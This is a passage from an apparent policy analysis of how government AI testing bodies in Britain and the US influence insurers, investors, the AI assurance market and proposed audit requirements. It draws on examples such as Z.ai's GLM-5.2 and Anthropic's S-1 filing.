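Here G is the use of GLM-5.2 and C is the use of the comparison model. If both started at 100 units a week, and GLM-5.2 fell to 90 while the other rose to 110, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 units. The subtraction removes anything that affects both models equally, such as a general rise in demand, but a price cut for only one of them would bias the estimate. Any effect also had at most four weeks to appear before customers had a newer model to try. The assessment cites a share value from 17 July, so it came out no earlier than that, and NIST records that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on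 14 August.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and its result is hard to predict. The centre found GLM-5.2 less secure than the leading American models, but also described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which a company renting out access to GLM-5.2 could use in its advertising.

### What an insurer would need

An underwriter pricing cover for an AI agent wants to know how often it fails and what a failure costs. Leaving out expenses and profit, the premium has to cover

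expected loss = failures per year × average cost of a failure.

If an AI booking agent makes 12 mistakes a year that cost $5,000 each, an insurer has to charge at least $60,000 a year to cover them. Convincing evidence that a safer agent makes half as many mistakes would lower that minimum to $30,000, and the saving would give the customer a reason to pay for testing.

Some insurers already use private evaluations. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in Armilla's assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to audits against its own standard for AI agents, which draws partly on NIST's risk framework. No insurer appears to have used a test by the UK institute or the US centre to set the price or conditions of a policy.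 Those tests mostly concern models, while insurers need to know about the finished product.

Insurers can also deal with uncertainty by refusing cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. Better tests might persuade some insurers to drop these exclusions for ordinary mistakes. They would do less for catastrophes, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often they would occur, and a single claim could bankrupt the insurer. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

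### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A developer that lost or gained a lot of business because of an institute's findings would therefore have good reason to mention it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and by Nolan's count about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks.

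Much of what Anthropic wrote about the US government concerns the government's power to stop sales. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned similar measures could return, last longer or cover more models. Neither account links the restrictions to a test by the US centre, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

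*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) had already described the government's ability to shut down the company's models as a problem for the share sale. Anthropic also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. This is a plausible account of how government action affects private spending, but it is a warning about what might happen, and lawyers write such risk factors broadly, partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

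Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, draws ten main conclusions from a close reading of the filing, and none concerns an institute's test result. The closest is that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) but will take other steps to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's fear of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety. Anthropic had already raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's figures, and no investor appears to have publicly cited an institute's test as a reason for investing.

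Share prices could provide better evidence. NIST (2026) records that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its Hong Kong listing in January to $65 billion on 17 July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. That rise came before the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, so it cannot show how investors reacted to the assessment. A researcher could compare the change in Z.ai's share price on the day of publication with the change expected from the wider market's movement. A sharp fall on a day without other news would suggest that investors took notice. The same test will be possible for Anthropic once its shares start trading.

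### Britain's market for outside checks

The institutes could affect private spending more directly in assurance, because the service that companies pay for closely resembles the institutes' own work. The British government has been trying to build this market since before it had an institute. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in Britain, only 84 of which specialised in it. Together, the 524 firms had about 12,500 employees and added just over £1 billion a year to the economy.

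Cavanaugh and Camilleri use the same figures to describe an ecosystem that grew up around the UK institute and the Bletchley summit. That probably gives the institute too much credit. The department published its count only a year after the institute opened, and most of the firms also sold other things. A consultancy with a team that checks banks' algorithms, for example, may have had that team for years before the institute existed.

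Forecasts for the market differ enormously. The annual growth rate that each one implies is

g = (final size ÷ starting size)^(1/years) − 1.

| Forecast | Who made it | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Over £6.5 billion in Britain by 2035 | UK government, 2024 | About 18% |
| Nearly £20 billion in Britain by 2030 | UK government, 2025, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report it | Over 60% |
| $276 billion worldwide by 2030 | Juniper Ventures, an investor in AI assurance, 2024 | Over 100% |

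The higher British forecast assumes "the right interventions", so it is more an ambition than a prediction. Even with the extra five years, the market would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach £20 billion by 2035. The worldwide figure is the highest that Cavanaugh and Camilleri found, and it comes from a company that would profit if other investors believed it.

The government's 2025 roadmap for the AI assurance industry focused on supply. It proposed a code of ethics and a common description of the skills an assessor needs, to prepare for certifying professionals later. It also announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. The fund equals about 1% of what the industry added to the economy in a year, so it can help pay for new testing tools but can hardly create a market.

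Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to do more on both supply and demand. If its free testing software, Inspect, became the industry standard, new assurance firms would not have to build their own, and British firms could hire people who already knew how to use it. They also propose a certification scheme, with requirements the institute would help write, that would give officials a list of suppliers for critical infrastructure. They think only domestic firms should carry out some of the infrastructure checks, and that certification could also help the firms win private customers.

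The purchasing part of this plan matters most. Participants in the US centre's workshops said that customers would not pay extra for monitoring, and a certificate is of little use to a firm whose customers don't ask for one. A government department that required certified checks on AI in the power grid would immediately create paying customers. But an institute that both wrote the requirements and supplied the software would have great power over a private market, and a flaw in Inspect could affect every firm that relied on it.

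Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, and they worry about overstretching its technical staff. For instance, they advise the institute against becoming a research funder, although it already runs a large grant programme. They want it to help set a research agenda with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, perhaps on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Better tools for identifying and tracing agents could eventually give assurance firms something new to sell.

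### Demand created by law

The draft Great American AI Act would create customers for assurance by requiring some AI developers to buy it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a framework for managing its models' risks and hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the US centre. These organisations would have access to company materials, check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and report their audits to the centre.

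This would give the centre far more influence over private spending than it has now. Developers would have to buy audits, and only companies licensed by the centre could sell them. But few developers have more than $500 million in revenue, so a new audit firm might depend on three or four customers and would badly need to keep each of them.

Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high grades to many bad mortgage securities while the banks that issued them paid the fees. The centre could withdraw a lenient auditor's licence, but only if it had staff who could recognise a bad audit. It could also assign auditors at random, which would remove much of their incentive to please developers, but that would require a change to the draft.

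Investors in assurance firms cannot yet count on this demand, because it depends on whether the next Congress enacts the draft.

### Approval, large firms and trade

The UK institute does not declare any model safe, but a customer may still read a test as approval. Anthropic's web page on voluntary commitments names the UK institute and the US centre as outside bodies that have tested its models. This is useful information, but a hurried buyer may not notice that the page is describing who did the tests rather than the results. Institutes could reduce the confusion by publishing a short statement of what they tested, what they left out and which version of the model they used.

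Voluntary tests can also become something like a permit. If customers come to expect them, a developer that refuses may lose sales without breaking any law. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* tells a parable about a drug company that skips a voluntary government safety review, after which some patients suffer severe side effects. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US centre early access to their models. According to Gizmodo, a June order then set up voluntary government access up to 30 days before release.

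In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) called for external evaluators but argued that compliance should not give developers a safe harbour (automatic legal protection). Without that protection, developers would still have a reason to look for dangers that the official test had missed.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has popularised a different objection, that regulation would protect the largest developers. In Newcomer's account of the argument, the current leaders would become "government-anointed winners" and new models could hardly compete. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* makes the same case against another proposal for compulsory audits, arguing that their fixed costs burden small teams most. Some evidence for this comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers just after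 the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018. The market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, and Google's share grew relative to its rivals'.

The revenue threshold in the American draft removes much of this objection, since a start-up with seven engineers would owe nothing. For a developer just above the threshold, though, an audit costing, say, $5 million would take about 1% of revenue, compared with less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. Fortune (2026) replied to Sacks more generally that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, which is true, but small firms can still disappear from a thriving industry. Charging for audits in proportion to revenue would deal with the problem better.

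Voluntary testing can favour large firms too. The institutes have limited staff and concentrate on the most capable models, so a small developer with a safe but less capable product may never get an official result to show its customers. Free software such as Inspect lets the developer run a recognised test itself, but customers may trust that result less.

The remaining concern is that the US centre's tests serve trade policy. NIST asks the centre to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. The order to stop publishing evidently hasn't covered assessments of Chinese models, since the centre's assessments of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 all came out after June. Buyers can therefore read about the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail, while American models now appear mainly as points of comparison.

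Political pressure has also affected who runs the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head, partly because of hostility to Anthropic. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in August that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on content manipulation by Chinese models. He saw this as a gap in the government's defences, but a foreign news company choosing a model would also lack the information.

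The centre's defenders can point to results that do not suit American companies, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a lower price. A centre that only wanted to sell American AI would probably have left out the prices. This makes its measurements more believable, but it does not answer the complaint about which models it reports on. The centre could answer that complaint by publishing equally full assessments of the leading American models.
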